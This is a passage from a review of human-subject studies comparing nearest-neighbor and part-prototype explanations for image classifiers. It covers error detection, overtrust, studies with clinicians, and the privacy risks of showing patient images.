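The harm on dogs also depended on the altered images. On unaltered dog photographs, with results weighted by how often each type occurs, people shown neighbors reached 82.88% accuracy. A program that accepted every answer with at least 50% confidence reached 81.14%, and people shown heatmaps or no explanation did worse than the program.

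The patch-matching study of Nguyen and colleagues used classifiers whose neighbors take part in the prediction. It had 709 online participants, with about 60 in each group, and half of the answers they judged were wrong. Its most useful feature is that some groups saw the same retrieved photographs with and without boxes around the five matched patches:

| Explanation | CUB birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
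| None | 65.50% ± 7.46 | 81.56% ± 5.54 |
| Plain nearest neighbors | 64.75% ± 7.14 | 75.76% ± 8.55 |
| EMD-Corr neighbors without boxes | 64.12% ± 7.07 | 77.72% ± 8.27 |
| EMD-Corr neighbors with boxes | 67.64% ± 7.44 | 78.87% ± 6.57 |
| CHM-Corr neighbors without boxes | 65.72% ± 8.14 | 77.56% ± 6.91 |
| CHM-Corr neighbors with boxes | 69.72% ± 9.08 | 77.23% ± 7.56 |

On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 and 4.0 points, and both differences were significant. On ImageNet, where people already recognize everyday objects such as toasters, the boxes made no significant difference. This is the closest available evidence on wholes and parts, but the parts were added to whole photographs rather than replacing them.

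Comparisons between other rows are weaker because each classifier's users saw different images and predictions. The score without explanations on ImageNet may therefore be high partly because the errors were easier to spot.

Better error detection barely improved final accuracy on birds. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final answers would be if the classifier kept its most confident answers and people judged the rest. Averaged over four classifiers, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 85.83% to 87.94%, but on birds only from 86.78% to 86.80%. With plain neighbors, accuracy on birds fell by 0.74 points.

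### What people make of part-prototypes

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, using bird photographs and 50 Mechanical Turk participants per study. They hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one task, a participant saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In the other, a participant saw explanations for four species and picked the correct one:

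| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 73.2% ± 24.9 | 66.0% ± 33.8 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 46.4% ± 35.9 | 37.2% ± 34.4 |
| Correct species picked from four | 54.5% ± 30.3 | 33.8% ± 15.9 |

Participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of ProtoTree's. The ProtoPNet figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way because individuals differed so much. ProtoPNet did help people choose among four species, as they did better than the 25% expected from guessing, but this test covered only images that the model had classified correctly.

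The baseline is guessing rather than a group without explanations, because people would have nothing to judge if they saw a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation. Kim and colleagues also simplified both displays by leaving out ProtoPNet's scores and weights and asking people to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree. Davoodi and colleagues object that hiding the scores departs from how the model reaches its answer. They also consider fine-grained similarity ratings unreliable, since people may disagree about what each point on the scale means.

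For ProtoTree, people's ratings hardly agreed with the model's similarity scores. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither of them significant. The p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with only ten data points, probably the ten ranked prototypes. If rank 1 is the closest match, a negative correlation would mean some agreement, so the ProtoPNet result is inconclusive.

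Davoodi and colleagues provide better evidence because they asked for a simple choice. Each participant saw two matches, both taken from the most important prototypes for their images, and could select either, both or neither as similar. The study covered birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. It made 1,984 such comparisons across seven methods:

| Method | Prototype judged a good patch | Match judged similar | Model's answer guessed |
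|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |

The percentages come without margins of error, but if the comparisons were spread evenly, each method received about 570 similarity judgments, which gives a margin of roughly four points. ProtoPNet and TesNet are therefore too close to rank, but people rejected more than half of the matches for every method. TesNet's results show that a prototype can be clear by itself and still match things that people find different.

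This fits the finding that a network can treat a bird's stomach as a head. Davoodi and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can classify an image correctly as long as the image is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if it doesn't look much like any of them. Using fewer prototypes may make an explanation easier to read but less believable. With seven prototypes for seven kinds of animal, TesNet was about 88% accurate, but the image parts and prototypes it matched looked very dissimilar.

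ProtoPool's low score in the last column has another cause. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so a participant saw up to three class numbers next to each match. Only 12% of its predictions stayed the same when Davoodi and colleagues kept just the ten most active prototypes, so showing ten prototypes summarizes the model poorly.

People value explanations even when they use them badly. On average, participants in *HIVE* would switch from an explained model to an unexplained one only if it was at least 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points in high-risk ones. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after learning their scores.

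Newer studies still mostly measure which explanations people prefer or whether people can predict the model's output. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to rate how similar generated prototypes looked to an image and to choose the explanation that fit the image better. *EPIC* (2025) also tested whether people could detect the model's errors. Its participants confidently recognized correct predictions on ImageNet and CUB but had trouble identifying wrong ones. They did better than chance at telling which of two classes the model had chosen.

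### Overtrust and cases from rival classes

Plausible examples can lead people to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have doubted. In the bird study by Nguyen and colleagues, people rejected 41.22% of wrong predictions when they saw no explanation, 33.22% when they saw plain neighbors, and 53.45% when they saw CHM-Corr's boxes.

Showing the nearest neighbors is likely to make a wrong prediction more convincing. If a program wrongly predicts species A, it then shows the five photographs of A that most resemble the bird, which are the best available evidence for the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain neighbors were also less varied than the photographs chosen by patch matching. They suggest that boxes on uninformative background may also have helped by giving people a reason to doubt the match.

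Showing rival classes is a more direct remedy. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, gave two groups of lay people five training photographs per bird. One group saw five of the predicted species. The other saw one from each of the model's five most probable species. Each person judged 30 predictions:

| | Five of the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
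| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% ± 15.02 | 49.31% ± 17.27 |
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% ± 7.73 | 79.78% ± 14.46 |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% ± 9.54 | 64.58% ± 8.06 |

An appendix lists 35 and 25 participants, but the reported trial counts, 990 and 810, match groups of 33 and 27. The ten-point gain has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4.5 points. About two of the ten points come from the first group happening to see more wrong predictions, 53% against 50%. If both groups had seen an equal mix of correct and wrong predictions, the scores would be 56.6% and 64.5%.

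The rival photographs helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. The second group, which saw these photographs, caught 49.31% of the errors and accepted 79.78% of the correct predictions. If the first group had rejected more answers at random until it caught as many errors, it would have accepted only about 59% of the correct predictions.

Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on how often the model is wrong. The classifier in the *PCNN* study was 88.59% accurate, but about half of the predictions that people judged were errors. The same acceptance and rejection rates give a different ranking at the model's real error rate:

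| Share of predictions that are wrong | Five of the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.6% | 64.5% |
| 29% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 11.41% (the model's own rate) | 83.2% | 76.3% |

At the classifier's real error rate, rival cases would help people catch about three more errors in every 100 predictions, but people would also reject ten more correct answers. That trade might be worth making when classifying tumors but not when identifying birds. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer and was right 88.59% of the time. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer, which they might not.

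The patch-matching study shows a similar reversal. Its overall scores imply that people shown plain neighbors accepted about 96% of correct predictions. At each classifier's real error rate, they would be right in about 87% of cases, compared with 83% for people shown no explanation and 81% for people shown CHM-Corr's boxes. A single overall accuracy doesn't show this trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

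The nearest case may not be the most useful one to show. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier research in which examples near the boundary between classes were often more informative than the closest ones. It also argues that non-experts need examples that clearly represent their class. These aims can conflict, since an image of a bird near the boundary between two species is a poor example of either.

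Examples don't always make people more trusting. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people predicted how an automated driver in a racing game would behave. One group saw prototypical situations, and the other got no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures without raising their overall confidence. The task is quite different from naming a bird, so the result only shows that overtrust is avoidable.

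### Studies with experts

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested part-prototypes with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation. The model, a ProtoPNet adapted to predict a range of about two weeks, displayed matching regions from earlier scans.

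| | Average error in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 ± 4.3 |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 ± 6.6 |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 ± 4.2 |
| Model alone | 9.4 |

The model's estimate clearly helped the clinicians. Adding the explanations brought a further improvement of 1.4 days, but this was not significant (p = 0.6), and practice could account for it because the order of the three rounds was fixed. Clinicians who copied the model would have done better than the group's average in any round. The clinicians weren't experts at this exact task, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye.

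The effect varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those who improved (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error), but nothing Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand predicted who would benefit. One clinician found that the heatmaps and boxes were often unrelated to the test image.

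Explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, without significantly changing their trust in the model. Nicolson and colleagues also measured the share of cases in which clinicians moved toward the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and ignored it otherwise. The share rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was also not a significant change. With ten participants, the study could easily miss a modest benefit.

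There is less evidence on whether retrieved cases help experts. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who used neighbors scored 76.67% ± 2.98, and the five who used GradCAM scored 68.00% ± 8.69. The test had no group without explanations, and the participants were experts on neural networks rather than on the objects in the pictures. The EEG specialists mentioned earlier ranked matches between recordings, which tests whether the matches look right but not whether they improve a diagnosis.

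Clinicians may also overtrust AI systems. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence in 11 of the 57 studies. Three of those 11 still reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

### Why the two kinds cannot yet be ranked

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an interview study, *Help Me Help the AI* (2022). In it, 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, saw mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three real identifications, two of them wrong. Fourteen preferred part-prototypes, because these resembled how birders think and teach. Participants agreed that whole examples were easy to understand, but many found them uninformative, and some thought they added little to the photographs the app already shows.

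The interviews measured only preference, and no model produced the explanations. However, 14 participants wanted to learn from explanations how to identify birds themselves, which suggests a use that the accuracy tests don't measure. Participants complained that the part-prototypes were cluttered and sometimes ambiguous, and some saw little point in matching feet, which distinguish few species.

It is tempting to fill the gap by combining the studies of bird photographs:

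| Study | Explanation | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Neighbors of the predicted species | 33.22% |
| *PCNN* | Neighbors of the predicted species | 22.28% |
| *HIVE* | ProtoPNet | 46.4% |
| *HIVE* | ProtoTree | 37.2% |

ProtoPNet scored 13 points higher than the better result for neighbors. But two studies that share several authors tested nearly the same explanation, photographs of the predicted species, and their scores differed by 11 points. Differences between studies can therefore be about as large as ProtoPNet's lead, so that lead may not be due to the type of explanation.

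*HIVE* also hid the species names and the model's confidence, while the patch-matching study showed both and introduced each species with six photographs. The participants, models and test images differed too. People in the *HIVE* study were more willing to reject predictions, right or wrong. They rejected 26.8% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, while people shown plain neighbors in the patch-matching study rejected about 4% of correct predictions.

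A useful trial would randomly assign people to see whole photographs, patches or no explanation, and would use the same encoder and test images for every group. The two classifiers would sometimes disagree, so the trial should use only images on which both give the same answer. If individual accuracies vary by about eight points, as in the bird studies, detecting a four-point difference would take roughly 63 people per group. The displays should also take a similar time to read, since a ProtoPNet study in *HIVE* took 13.6 minutes on average and a heatmap study about seven.

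### Privacy of the displayed images

In medicine, every example shown to the user comes from a patient's data. A whole image can reveal more about that patient than a patch. A chest X-ray may show a pacemaker, an old fracture or a date in the corner, and a photograph of a skin condition may include a face. The recorded label also reveals the patient's diagnosis. A small patch of lung usually wouldn't identify anyone, although a patch of skin with a tattoo might.

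That advantage disappears if the program shows the patch inside its source image, as many part-prototype displays do. None of the human studies described here measured whether participants could recognize a patient from either kind of example, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The two methods also differ in how many patients' images they may show. A neighbor classifier may show any image in its collection, depending on the query, so the hospital needs permission to display all of them. A projected ProtoPNet shows only images from a fixed set. The ultrasound model of Nicolson and colleagues has 65 prototypes, so there are at most 65 source images to check before anyone uses it. A hospital could limit a neighbor classifier in the same way by storing only cases that patients have agreed to share, though this would reduce its coverage. Permission for one use doesn't extend to all others.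 The consent forms in the ultrasound study, for example, rule out sharing its data.

Hospitals can also alter the images by cropping them, blurring a face or removing text. But a retrieved case is valuable partly because it is unmodified. If the program alters only the displayed copy, the person doesn't see exactly what the model compared, and the removed part may be what produced the match. If the program alters the image before embedding it, the similarity score is accurate for the displayed picture, but the example is still not the original case, and the change could affect the prediction.

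A generated picture avoids displaying a patient's scan, but it has no recorded diagnosis or outcome that a doctor could look up. Storing only embeddings doesn't guarantee privacy, because a decoder can sometimes rebuild the original picture from them, as in the digit model of Li and colleagues.
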